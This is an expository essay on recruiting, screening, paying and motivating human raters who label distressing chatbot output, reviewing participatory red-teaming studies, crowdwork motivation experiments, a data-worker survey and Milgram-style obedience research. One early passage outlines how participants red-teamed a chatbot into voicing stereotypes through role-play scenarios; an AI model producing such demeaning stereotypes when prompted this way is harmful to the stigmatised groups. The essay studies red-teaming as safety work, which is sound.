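People who have experienced a particular prejudice may notice it where other raters would not. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, tested this kind of recruitment in South Korea. They invited people who had studied at universities outside the Seoul area, which are called *jibangdae*, a derogatory term. Graduates of these universities often face prejudice at work, in friendships and in dating.

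The announcement warned applicants that they might see offensive material about their education. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, 20 took part. After 20 minutes of training, each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about *jibangdae*. They completed psychological questionnaires before and after, and were then interviewed. The researchers told them they could stop at any time and still receive full pay.

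The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many drew on their own lives. One private tutor had heard from older students that parents in his area wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and later disparages him to a friend. Others used job interviews, blind dates and family meals.

Even in one short session, participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and they became more conscious of stigma. Their regard for their own group also appeared to fall, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One said that because the chatbot had learned from society at large, its insults felt like the whole world speaking. Another, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of having tried to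 make it call *jibangdae* students inferior.

Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Participants spoke of pride in their skill and of protecting others from the same prejudice, and several became more sceptical of chatbots. Some felt hurt and proud at once, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed much of the harm.

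The study can't show that these participants found more faults than outsiders would have, because it had no comparison group and the participants judged their own success. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research, though, in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. The study also had no follow-up measurements, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted.

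People can contribute knowledge of a community without attacking their own identity. For *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) had 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders test ChatGPT-5 in a workshop. The leaders raised harms to whole communities as well as individual users. The workshop shows what such experts can add, but 11 people from three traditions cannot establish what believers in general think.

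The case for including affected people is strongest when the developer is deciding what counts as harm, and weaker for routine labelling. In the invented project, people with experience of self-harm could help write the instructions and review replies on which other raters disagree. They would influence the standard without each having to read 900 replies, though those who want the full rating job should be free to take it.

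People recruited for their lived experience should also be paid as experts. Kim and colleagues argue that compensation should recognise lived experience, but they paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Bianet's figure for credentialed specialists is $150 or more. A small academic study has less money than an AI company, but a company that calls both groups experts would find such a gap hard to defend.

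### Screening for resilience

Resilience screening is meant to identify applicants whom the material is likely to harm. Kim and colleagues screened applicants with a questionnaire about symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They excluded seven applicants who reported any sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling.

This was a reasonable precaution, but the study could not show whether it worked, because nobody observed how the excluded applicants would have coped. Passing did not guarantee safety, since there were still five worrying reactions. Participants' earlier accounts of their own sensitivity also predicted little. Two had said that *jibangdae* stereotypes did not make them uncomfortable at all, but both later described shame or pain. Participants who were happier with their university tended to show smaller increases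 in distress, but a correlation of −0.45 among 20 people is too uncertain to use for selection.

Even a fairly accurate test would make many mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would suffer serious symptoms, and a test flags 14 of them but also flags 16 of the 80 who would have been fine. The developer then rejects 30 people, more than half of them needlessly, and the 70 who pass include six whom the work will harm. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever most applicants are not at risk.

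Those needless rejections may affect some groups more than others. Questions about past treatment or trauma can exclude people with a disability or mental illness who would do the job well, and people who have survived violence or fled a war. Many countries restrict what employers can ask about health before a job offer, though contractors may have less protection. Carnahan and McFarland's rule excluded men if a close relative had received psychiatric treatment. That might be tolerable for a brief study, but it would be a poor reason to deny someone work.

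Resilience screening can also remove the people a developer most needs. Kim and colleagues wanted participants who had suffered from *jibangdae* stereotypes, but had to exclude those with certain signs of trauma. Surviving self-harm could likewise make someone both a valued expert and an unacceptable risk.

Passing the screening questionnaire can later count against a rater. If the rater falls ill after months of reading violent text, a manager may decide that they were unusually fragile or hid something in their answers, and leave the workload unchanged. Raters who fear this have a reason to conceal symptoms, both at recruitment and afterwards.

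A confidential conversation with a clinician who doesn't report to the project manager is safer. The clinician can explain the risks and help applicants decide whether to decline, work shorter sessions or avoid certain topics. The developer learns only which arrangements the applicant needs. Access to support and sick pay should never depend on the result, and the developer still needs to limit raters' exposure.

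### How many applicants the project needs

The invented project needs 40 raters who stay to the end. If 75% of applicants continue after full disclosure, 50% of those pass the screening test, and 80% of those who start also finish, then 30% of applicants will finish (0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80). The developer therefore needs about 134 applicants (40 ÷ 0.30 = 133.3). These rates are assumed for the example, and a real developer would have to estimate them from a pilot.

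| Stage | Assumed rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | | 134 |
| Continue after full disclosure | 75% | about 100 |
| Pass screening and start | 50% | about 50 |
| Finish | 80% | about 40 |

Disclosure comes before screening so that nobody takes a test on disturbing material without first agreeing to see it. If the paid test lasts half an hour, testing 100 people takes 50 hours, compared with 600 hours for the labelling.

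If each applicant has an independent 30% chance of finishing, 134 applicants would produce an average of 40 finishers, but the chance of getting at least 40 is only a little better than even. About 160 applicants would raise that chance above 90%. The assumed rates matter as much. If only 60% of starters finish instead of 80%, the developer needs 178 applicants to expect 40 finishers. If Hedblom and colleagues' 25% increase carried over to this work, an advertisement that would otherwise attract 108 people would attract 135, but material about self-harm may deter people who would be willing to work with street pictures.

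The developer should also look at who leaves at each stage. Suppose 100 people take the test, and 20 of them have personal experience of self-harm. If six of those 20 pass, along with 44 of the other 80, the overall pass rate is 50%, but people with that experience fall from 20% of those tested to 12% of those who start. A voluntary, anonymous survey could reveal such a gap, and the developer could then check whether those applicants made mistakes on clear cases or disagreed with the researchers about borderline ones.

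## Paying raters and telling them the work matters

A developer can motivate its raters with money, a reason to care about the work, or both. Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, note that in earlier research higher pay generally made crowdworkers more willing to accept a task or faster at doing it, but a developer also wants accuracy. *More than fun and money*, a survey of 431 Mechanical Turk workers, found that pay and other external rewards strongly affected how long people spent on the platform, but that enjoyment mattered more to many of them. They liked having some freedom in their work and using different skills. Judging 900 chatbot replies about self-harm offers little of that enjoyment, so a developer is likely to appeal to the work's purpose.

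### Tumour cells or "objects of interest"

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested such an appeal on 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the US and India, who did not know they were in an experiment. All of them marked cells in medical images, but they were randomly assigned one of three descriptions of the job. The first group were told that researchers had more images than they could label and needed help finding tumour cells. The second group were told only to find "objects of interest". The third group got the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that nobody would keep their labels.

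Before starting, everyone had to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz, both unpaid. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second, and so on down to 2 cents, where the rate stayed for the remaining images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes, and workers could stop after any image.

| | Cancer research | No context | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
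| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Mentioning cancer research raised participation by 4.6 percentage points compared with giving no context (95% confidence interval about 1 to 9). It raised the share of people who labelled at least five images by 8.5 points (about 4 to 13). Both estimates are adjusted for country.

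The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The adjusted gain was 0.7 points, with an interval from about −3 to 4. It is smaller than the gap in the table because it weights each image equally, while the table weights each worker equally. Both figures leave out everyone who quit before finishing an image. The cancer message could have made some workers more accurate without raising the average if it also kept careless people who would otherwise have left.

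Workers who knew that their labels would be discarded were 7.2 points less accurate than the no-context group. They also knew that nobody would check their labels, which probably explains the drop more than a sense that the work was pointless does. Those who finished rated the task about as meaningful as the no-context group did.

Chandler and Kapelner conclude that people accept less pay for meaningful work, but this is their weakest result. The seven-cent difference between the cancer and no-context groups was not statistically significant. Some of it may also come from the pay scheme, in which each additional image paid less, so people who labelled more images tended to earn less per hour.

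Accuracy was 14 points lower on images that workers labelled after their tenth, perhaps because the people who labelled that many were rushing. A developer whose message keeps raters working longer should check the later judgements separately.

The experiment's labels probably did not help any cancer researcher, because the images were ten edited look-alikes. A developer should not deceive raters in this way. Raters who found out would have good reason to distrust the developer's next message about the purpose of their work.

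### A charitable donation that increased cheating

A good cause can also make workers less honest. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something good, or are linked to it, feel freer to behave badly in other ways.

Researchers hired Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe ten scanned snippets of text in German, a language few of the workers were likely to know. Workers received 10% of the fee on accepting the job and the rest on finishing. Before transcribing each snippet, they had to say whether it was legible, and reporting it as unreadable did not reduce their fee. The researchers had also approved everyone's work on the platform beforehand, so cheating could not damage a worker's record.

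They could detect cheating in two ways. Since they had blurred only one snippet in ten, they knew when a worker falsely called a readable one unreadable. They also counted anyone who took the advance and did not finish as cheating. The second measure is questionable because it treats someone who honestly gave up the same as someone who never meant to do the work.

The researchers varied the pay and whether workers saw a message about donations to UNICEF's education programmes. Most who saw it had already accepted the job, but one group saw it before deciding whether to accept.

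| Pay | Donation as a share of wages | Message | Workers who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | None | None | 20.9% |
| $1.26 | None | None | 19.8% |
| $1.20 | 5% | The firm donates | 24.7% |
| $1.20 | 5% | The firm donates on workers' behalf | 27.1% |
| $1.20 | 5% | The firm donates (shown before acceptance) | 22.6% |
| $0.90 | 40% | The firm donates | 30.0% |

The main result is the difference between the 20.9% in the first row and the 25.9% in the third and fourth rows combined. The confidence interval for this five-point increase runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points, so the true effect could be very small. The share of workers who falsely reported unreadable text rose significantly, from 5.6% to 8.7%, while the share who took the advance without finishing barely changed. The overall increase therefore came mainly from false reports, the less ambiguous kind of cheating.

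The 2017 working paper reports more than 3,000 workers and 20% more shirkers, while the published version, also called *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, reports more than 1,500 workers and 24% more shirkers. Both almost certainly describe the same experiment. About 3,000 people accepted the job across all six groups, but the main comparison uses only three of those groups, with 1,514 people. In that comparison, the share of shirkers rose from 20.9% to 25.9%, a relative increase of 24%. Including the group that saw the message before accepting the job lowers the increase to about 19%, close to the working paper's 20%.

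The 24% increase in shirkers is relative, so it can sound larger than it is. If 10% of raters would shirk without any message, 12.4% would shirk with one. Among the 40 raters in the invented project, that is about five people instead of four. At List and Momeni's higher starting rate, it would be about ten instead of eight.

The evidence that moral licensing caused the increase in cheating is weaker than the evidence that cheating increased. If workers cheat because they feel they have earned moral credit, a donation made on their behalf should increase cheating more than one made by the firm. It did (27.1% versus 24.7%), but the difference could easily be chance. List and Momeni acknowledge that workers may instead have expected a charitable employer to be lenient.

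### When the good cause is the task itself

The donation was unrelated to the German text, so a worker could skip a readable snippet without affecting any child's schooling. But a rater who skims a dangerous reply undermines the purpose of the work, and so has less of an excuse. In this respect, telling raters that their labels will make a chatbot safer is closer to the cancer message, which did not measurably reduce accuracy, while promising to donate to a mental health charity is closer to the UNICEF message.

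Moral licensing might still affect raters whose work is useful. Someone who has agreed to read upsetting material for the public good may feel entitled to rush through the last hundred replies. Neither experiment tested this or used a task that many people would find wrong, so they provide little evidence about whether people persist in such work.

The transcription result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Hedblom, List and colleagues, in which a firm's social mission attracted more productive workers who made fewer mistakes. This may be because an advertisement changes who applies, while a message after hiring reaches people who came for other reasons. List and Momeni hoped to test this with the group that saw the message before accepting. But about 95% of workers accepted with or without the message, so there was little self-selection. That group's cheating rate did not differ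 reliably from either of the others.

List and Momeni's method of catching cheats would not work well for distressing material. In the invented project, raters may skip a reply that they don't want to read. The method depends on knowing which snippets are legible, and no developer can know which replies a particular person can bear. A manager who treats every skip as cheating will punish the raters the option is meant to protect. It would be fairer to ask a rater who skips often whether the batch is too upsetting, and to choose a pay scheme that doesn't reward skipping.

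The transcription experiment also gives developers a reason not to fund donations out of wages. Five of the six groups cost the researchers the same $1.26 per finished job. Of the workers who received the full amount, 19.8% cheated, compared with 30% of those who received $0.90 while the rest went to UNICEF. Because no group received $0.90 without a donation, the experiment can't separate the effect of lower pay from that of the message.

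### Performance pay and evaluation by AI

A developer could also pay for results, but this might weaken people's wish to help for its own sake, which economists call crowding out. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, a paper published by the IZA network of labour economists. They paid 2,280 Americans $2 each to take part in a study and asked whether they would also spend a few minutes on a prosocial task. The 1,491 who agreed then learned that the task was to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank.

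Some volunteers could earn a cent for each point their message scored out of 100, and $10 more if it was among the best 20. The researchers also told volunteers whether people or an AI system would score the messages. Among volunteers not offered this pay, those who expected human judges wrote for an average of 294 seconds.

Performance pay led people to work about 42 seconds (14%) longer when the judges were human and 26 seconds (8.8%) longer when the judge was an AI. It did not reduce the effort that volunteers put into an optional extra task, so there was no sign that it crowded out their intrinsic motivation. But the messages hardly improved. With human judges, performance pay raised the average score by less than one point out of 100, well within the margin of error. A developer that pays raters for performance may likewise get longer sessions without better judgements.

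AI evaluation reduced effort mainly among volunteers who cared less about the cause. Those who gave food shortages a below-median priority spent 36 fewer seconds writing when they weren't paid for performance and 40 fewer when they were, so performance pay did not make up for the effect of AI evaluation. More committed volunteers showed no detectable change.

Volunteers thought the AI was worse than people at recognising a good message, but this belief explained only about a quarter of the lost effort. The researchers also told one group, truthfully, that the AI would consider how sympathetic and relatable a message was. That group believed this but didn't rate the AI more highly or work harder. Volunteers had not yet seen any scores, so they were reacting to the idea of an AI judge rather than to its mistakes, and a more accurate grader might get the same reaction.

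The participants were volunteers on a task of about five minutes, and a rater who needs the income may not feel free to work less. Still, the result suggests that when developers use AI to check raters' work, the raters who care least about the project may read less carefully, and a bonus may not prevent this.

### What US data workers report about pay

AWU-CWA, the union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers' accounts can show what it is like to depend on data work, which experiments that vary a payment by a few cents cannot.

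The *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* by TechEquity and the AWU-CWA union is good evidence that certain practices exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and the survey's introduction stated that the results would support efforts to "build worker power", so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The summary gives 86% as the share of respondents who worry about meeting their financial responsibilities, but the detailed figures are 63% who worry often and 26% who worry sometimes, which makes 89%.

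Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone who worked 29 paid hours at $15 and waited another eight hours without pay would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

The work was insecure as well as badly paid. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and nearly a third had been suspended from work at some point, usually without pay. Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear how to remain in good standing.

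Some raters found purpose in the work. One former victims' advocate always signed up for sensitive tasks because "someone has to train the bot". But 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 54% were concerned about its use for surveillance. A general message about building helpful AI may not persuade people who hold these views. A specific statement of how the labels will be used and what the developer has ruled out is more likely to persuade them, because they can compare it with the task they are given.

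### Hourly pay and piece pay

Under piece pay, a rater earns a fixed amount for each judgement. Suppose the invented project pays 30 cents for each of its 36,000 judgements, or $10,800 in all. A rater who takes the expected minute per reply earns $18 an hour. At 40 seconds per reply the rate is $27, and at 90 seconds it is $12. Raters therefore earn the least per hour on borderline replies, which need the most careful reading.

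Hourly pay removes this penalty, but the developer then pays for slow work. If raters average 75 seconds per reply, the project takes 750 hours instead of 600 and costs $13,500. Developers often try to control this cost with a timer, which can bring back the problems of piece pay. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a rater might spend ten minutes reviewing a video but be paid for only the five that the system allowed. More than half of the respondents whose jobs had such time targets said the targets were often too short for accurate work.

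The problem with piece pay is clearest in red teaming. A former worker for Outlier, a data work platform, described a project that gave workers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing to those who failed. Two hours of skilled but unsuccessful attacks are useful evidence that a model is robust. When a developer pays only for successes, testers earn nothing for producing that evidence, and they have a reason to exaggerate minor faults or try increasingly nasty attacks as the deadline approaches.

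For ambiguous tasks, hourly pay is the better default. The developer can estimate a reasonable pace from a paid pilot and talk to raters who are far slower than that, without automatically cutting their pay. The rate should cover training, breaks and waiting. Hourly pay also removes most of the incentive to skip replies dishonestly, because a rater who skips one spends the paid time on the next.

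### Extra pay for distressing work

Reading about self-harm is harder on raters than labeling pedestrians, and it seems fair to pay them extra for it. An extra $6 an hour on the invented project would cost $3,600 for 600 hours.

Paying this premium for each graphic reply would encourage raters to seek out more graphic material or to call a mild reply graphic. Paying it for every hour on the project avoids this problem, but a rater who has had enough must then take a 25% pay cut, from $24 an hour to $18, to move to milder work. Some raters may stay too long to avoid the cut.

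Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the contractor Accenture, suggested to AWU-CWA and TechEquity that work with sensitive content be limited to between six months and a year, after which people would move to other work at equivalent pay. This makes the premium more expensive for the developer, and colleagues who have always done milder work may resent earning less for the same tasks. But without a guarantee like this, the premium rewards raters for ignoring signs that they should stop.

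### High pay and desperate applicants

A more basic objection to paying well for harmful work is what research ethicists call undue inducement. Someone who is behind on the rent may accept work at $24 an hour that they would otherwise refuse, and may play down the risk or hide a history of trauma to get it. On this view, modest pay protects people because only those who are comfortable with the material will apply.

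Evidence from the existing market gives little support to that view. The Stanford Social Innovation Review, citing Time magazine, reports that Sama paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour to review text describing murder, rape and child sexual abuse for OpenAI. In the US survey, a Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying said that opting out of sensitive content might mean having no tasks, and 11% of respondents said they would be fired if they did not sign a consent form for such content. These people did not need high pay to accept harmful work, because they had too few alternatives.

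Cutting pay can even concentrate the harm among the people the objection is meant to protect. If the invented project lowers its rate from $24 to $8, an applicant who can earn $15 elsewhere will probably take that job instead. An applicant with no other offer may still accept, and will then have less money for rest or treatment if the work makes them ill.

The objection is still right that money can distort a decision, particularly a decision to stop. A developer could pay $360 for the 15 hours as $24 an hour throughout, or as $10 an hour plus a $210 bonus for finishing. A rater who wants to stop after ten hours gives up $120 under the first scheme but $260 under the second, or $52 for each remaining hour. The bonus puts far more pressure on someone who is already struggling. Before considering a lower wage, a developer worried about undue inducement should remove completion bonuses and limit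 how much distressing material each person sees.

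## Why people carry on with a labelling task they dislike

A completion bonus gives raters an obvious reason to continue with work they dislike, but people often continue even when they would lose nothing by stopping. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly with tasks in which participants believe they are hurting someone, and they still disagree about the cause. Project managers should be careful about giving instructions if people continue mainly because someone in charge tells them to, and just as careful about praising the work's purpose if people continue mainly because they believe in it.

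### Milgram's experiments and two explanations of them

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited people for what he described as a study of how punishment affects learning. Each participant played a teacher and tested the memory of a learner, an actor who sat out of sight. For every mistake, the teacher had to press a switch that supposedly gave the learner a stronger electric shock, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts.

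When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used four prompts, moving to the next one only if the last had failed:

1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Milgram himself proposed that people facing an authority enter an "agentic state". They may still be very distressed, but they stop seeing themselves as responsible and come to regard themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes.

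In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher propose a different explanation, engaged followership. On this account, participants identify with the scientific project and trust the experimenter as its representative. They continue, even though they know that the learner seems to be suffering, because they think the research is worth it.

Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, and the results varied enormously. As Birney, Reicher and colleagues recount in *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), the share who reached 450 volts fell to 48% when he moved from Yale to commercial premises, and to 20% when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. According to Scientific American, it was below 20% when two other apparent participants refused to go on, and zero when two experimenters gave conflicting instructions. Haslam, Loughnan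 and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found an overall rate of 43.6%. (This is Nick Haslam, a different psychologist.)

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article from July 2026, cites historical research suggesting that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance. His 65% figure is therefore not a natural rate of obedience. The variations on his experiment also don't settle which explanation is right. Moving it away from Yale, for example, made both the experimenter look less like an authority and the study look less like important science.

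Milgram also asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Fully obedient participants assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves, which fits poorly with Milgram's theory that they felt like mere instruments. Grzyb and Dolinski defend the theory in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025). They point out that participants answered afterwards, when they had reason to blame themselves, and may have felt differently while pressing the switches.

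The prompts seem to offer a better test, because only the fourth is clearly an order. When the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated a version of the experiment, 64% of participants who heard the first prompt continued, compared with 46% of those who heard the second, 10% of those who heard the third and none of those who heard the fourth. But everyone who heard the fourth prompt had already resisted the other three, so they might have refused whatever the experimenter said next.

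### Choosing insults for nurses and families

Haslam, Reicher and Birney (*Nothing by mere authority*, 2014) gave each prompt to a different group to separate the effect of its wording from the effect of its position in the sequence. They also replaced the shocks with a labelling task, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to raters.

The researchers emailed people who had volunteered for research at the University of Exeter and offered them no payment. The email described a project on how the brain forms impressions of other people. The 100 participants then saw 30 photographs of groups online and had to choose one of five words to describe each group. All the words were negative, such as "deceitful", "lazy" and "cruel".

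The first photograph showed the Ku Klux Klan, so the choice was easy. Later photographs showed soldiers, traffic wardens, chefs and nurses, and the last showed a family walking in a park. The researchers ordered the photographs using ratings from 151 other people, so that each group was a little more pleasant than the one before. After every choice, participants saw the prompt for their experimental condition above two buttons, one to continue and one to stop.

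| Prompt | Average stopping point (of 30) | Reached the last photograph | Completed the final questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 21.7 | 24% | 68% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 26.9 | 64% | 88% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 23.0 | 56% | 64% |
| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 19.5 | 44% | 52% |

The prompt "The experiment requires that you continue" did best on all three measures. The largest gap was in how many people reached the last photograph. Sixteen of the 25 people who saw this prompt did so, compared with six of the 25 who saw "Please continue". The prompt probably helped, but the groups were so small that the size of the effect is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 40-percentage-point difference runs from 15 to 65 points.

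The evidence about orders is weaker. Haslam and colleagues conclude that people "do not naturally obey orders", and the group told that it had no choice stopped earliest on average. Yet 11 of its members reached the last photograph, almost twice as many as in the "Please continue" group. Across the four prompts, resemblance to an order had almost no correlation (0.05) with getting people to the end. The claim that people had no choice was also obviously false, because it appeared above a button for stopping. Some participants may have objected to the falsehood more than to the command.

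The experiment can't show whether science itself motivated people. Before it began, 25 judges classified each prompt as a request, an order, a reference to the experiment's scientific requirements or a justification. The more often they linked a prompt to science, the more often they called it a justification, with a perfect correlation across the four prompts. Participants may therefore have continued because they cared about science, or because any reason is better than none. More prompts, such as one giving a commercial reason, could have separated these possibilities.

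The study also had no group without a prompt, so the science prompt may have encouraged people or the other prompts may have put them off. Nearly four fifths of the participants were women, and all were White British because the ethics committee had ruled out members of ethnic minorities. Unlike Milgram's learner, the people in the photographs could not protest.

The 68 people who completed the final questionnaire had found it hard to continue, with an average comfort score of 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 7. They identified with psychological science (5.41) but not much with the researchers (3.02). Haslam and colleagues suggest that people can follow researchers as representatives of science without liking them, and acknowledge that this needs testing. The scores did not differ significantly between prompts, so there was no sign that the science prompt worked by making people identify more with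 science. But a third of participants did not complete the questionnaire, which could have hidden a difference.

### Neuroscience against social science

If people continue because they believe in science, they should continue longer when a study seems more scientific. Birney and colleagues tested this in three experiments, using the same photographs and negative words but none of Milgram's prompts. Participants learned that the study came from either a neuroscience group or a social science group. A banner on each page repeated the group's name, with a picture of a brain or of two people talking.

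In Study 1, with 198 unpaid postgraduates, the neuroscience group labelled an average of 22.8 photographs and the social science group 18.1, a fairly clear difference. The researchers did not register their predictions before this study, but they did for the next three.

For Study 2, the researchers recruited 520 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid them £1.50 each. Many had not understood the task, and some of the words were difficult for non-native English speakers. Birney read everyone's comments without knowing who was in which group, and the researchers kept only the 396 people who had clearly understood the task. Among these, the neuroscience group labelled 27.5 photographs and the social science group 25.8, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The effect disappeared when the researchers included all 520 people.

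The exclusions were reasonable, since someone who misunderstands a task can't object to it for the right reasons. But the effect is small and depends on which participants are included, so it needs to be replicated.

In Study 3, Birney and colleagues tried to repeat the result with 382 people who reported being fluent in English, but found no difference. They suggest that the Covid-19 pandemic was responsible. They ran the study in December 2020, when governments relied on social science to limit infections, and participants rated the two fields as equally important. The researchers had foreseen this problem and added the question about importance beforehand, so they didn't come up with the explanation only after seeing the results. However, participants still rated neuroscience as a much "harder" science, and the first two studies had used that rating to measure whether a field seemed typically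 scientific.

In Study 4, Birney and colleagues dropped the comparison and asked 306 people about their experience after they had stopped or finished. Those who thought the study more scientific tended to dislike the task less, and those who disliked it less tended to label more photographs. This was one of several indirect links; others included links through trust in the researchers and happiness at having taken part. But the direct correlation between how scientific people thought the study was and how many photographs they labelled was only 0.01.

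Because participants answered at the end, cause and effect could also be reversed. Someone who has just described 30 groups of people in insulting terms has a reason to decide that the task wasn't so bad and that the science was sound.

Simpler measures from Study 3 may be more useful to a developer. People who disliked the task more tended to label fewer photographs (a correlation of −0.35), but how worthwhile they thought the study was had no detectable relationship with the number they labelled (0.08). Although participants had never met the researchers and could have left with one click, they reported feeling strongly obliged to them to continue as far as they could, averaging 5.94 out of 7.

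### A dull reason and a real shock

Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, tested the effect of a reason with real consequences. She recruited 180 people in pairs, who took turns giving and receiving mildly painful shocks. The person assigned to give shocks heard an order through headphones on each of 96 trials, and 64 of the orders were to give a shock. A live video showed the other person's hand twitching.

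Caspar gave half the participants a cover story that she was measuring muscle activity during button presses to check an earlier brain study. She attached electrodes to their fingers to make it convincing. She gave the other half no reason, and if they asked, she said they would find out at the end.

People who had a reason refused 20.4% of the orders to give a shock, compared with 43.3% among those without one. Of the 90 people with a reason, 37 reported deliberately disobeying at least once, compared with 71 of the 90 without. Money had an effect of similar size. When participants earned five cents for each shock they gave, they refused 25.1% of the orders, compared with 45.4% when they earned nothing extra.

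The reason given, muscle activity, was not especially inspiring, so people may need only a plausible reason to continue. Withholding the reason may also have made the other half suspicious, in which case the explanation itself had less effect than the figures suggest.

Caspar's other results fit engaged followership less well. Participants' identification with the experimenter was unrelated to how often they refused. When she asked the 70 participants who had not deliberately disobeyed for their reasons, 31 mentioned science, 31 mentioned respect for authority, and 17 thought the shock was tolerable. Some gave more than one of these reasons.

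In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, an undated manuscript that cites work from 2025, Le and Caspar gave a similar task to 70 people of varied nationalities in Belgium and split them into halves by how strongly they identified with the experimenter. Both halves refused about equally often. But even the lower half averaged 4.46 on a seven-point scale, so the comparison included few people who felt distant from the experimenter. The study also measured attachment to the experimenter, while Haslam and colleagues think that attachment to the cause matters more. In an exploratory analysis, people who felt more responsible for what they did refused more often.

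### A marketing study and the fear of being rude

Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, tested whether obedience depends on a scientific purpose or setting. They ran a modern version of Milgram's experiment that stops at 150 volts, a limit Burger introduced to protect participants. Some people believed they were helping with scientific research and others with marketing. Some took part at a university and others elsewhere. Neither difference significantly affected obedience, which was close to the levels Milgram observed.

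The lack of a significant difference between the scientific and marketing framings is hard to reconcile with the idea that people continue for the sake of science. It fits better with the idea that any respectable reason will do, because a marketing study has a purpose too. But it doesn't prove that the two framings work equally well, particularly if nearly everyone continues under both, which would leave little room for a difference.

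Grzyb and Dolinski also object to engaged followership by arguing that the photograph experiment has little to do with Milgram's, because its participants harmed nobody and faced no authority in person. These differences are a good reason not to use the experiment to explain torture or genocide. They matter less for understanding raters, who also sit at a screen and apply words they may think wrong to people they will never meet.

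The reasons Milgram's participants gave for continuing are also open to dispute. In *Normalizing trust* (2017), Hollander and Turowetz analysed interviews held immediately after the experiment. Only 11 of 46 participants spontaneously said they had continued because the experiment was important. More often, they said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them cause serious harm. In surveys long afterwards, participants were proud of having contributed to science, but by then, as The Psychologist points out, they had learned what the research was really about.

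In *A truth that does not always speak its name* (2018), Haslam and Reicher replied that the interviews put participants on the defensive about their conduct and gave them little reason to talk about science. They also argued that trust in the experimenter is itself a sign of shared identity. The first point is fair, but the second makes the theory harder to test, because people can trust an expert without sharing the expert's goals, as most airline passengers do. In *Multiple compliant processes* (2018), Hollander and Turowetz concluded that engaged followership is one of several explanations supported by evidence.

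Participants may also have carried on because they feared confronting the experimenter. Milgram noted that they dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a 2024 analysis by the philosopher Raphaël Künstler, who divided the versions of the experiment by whether stopping required an open clash. An average of 54.6% of participants completed the experiment in versions that required a clash, compared with 11.3% in those that didn't. These versions differed in other ways too, so confrontation may not account for the whole gap.

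In the first photograph experiment, 47 of the 100 people reached the end even though they could stop by pressing a button, without talking to anyone, so fear of confrontation can't explain why they continued. But they were only choosing unkind words, and they might have stopped much sooner if they had believed that each click caused pain.

### An appeal to a reluctant guard

In a recording from the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, David Jaffe, a student who played the warden, appealed to a good cause to persuade a guard to be tougher. He told the guard, John Mark, who had been holding back, that the experimenters hoped to help reform prisons by showing the public how guards behave, and that they needed guards who behaved that way. Mark replied that if it were up to him, he would let things cool off.

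Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel treat the conversation as evidence that the experimenters recruited the guards to a supposedly noble project. Zimbardo and Haney, who ran the experiment, dispute this. They argue that encouraging a passive guard to take part does not explain the abuses that other guards devised themselves. The recording shows that the organisers tried to overcome Mark's reluctance by appealing to a worthy cause. Because he resisted, it can't show that the appeal worked, let alone that it made other guards cruel.

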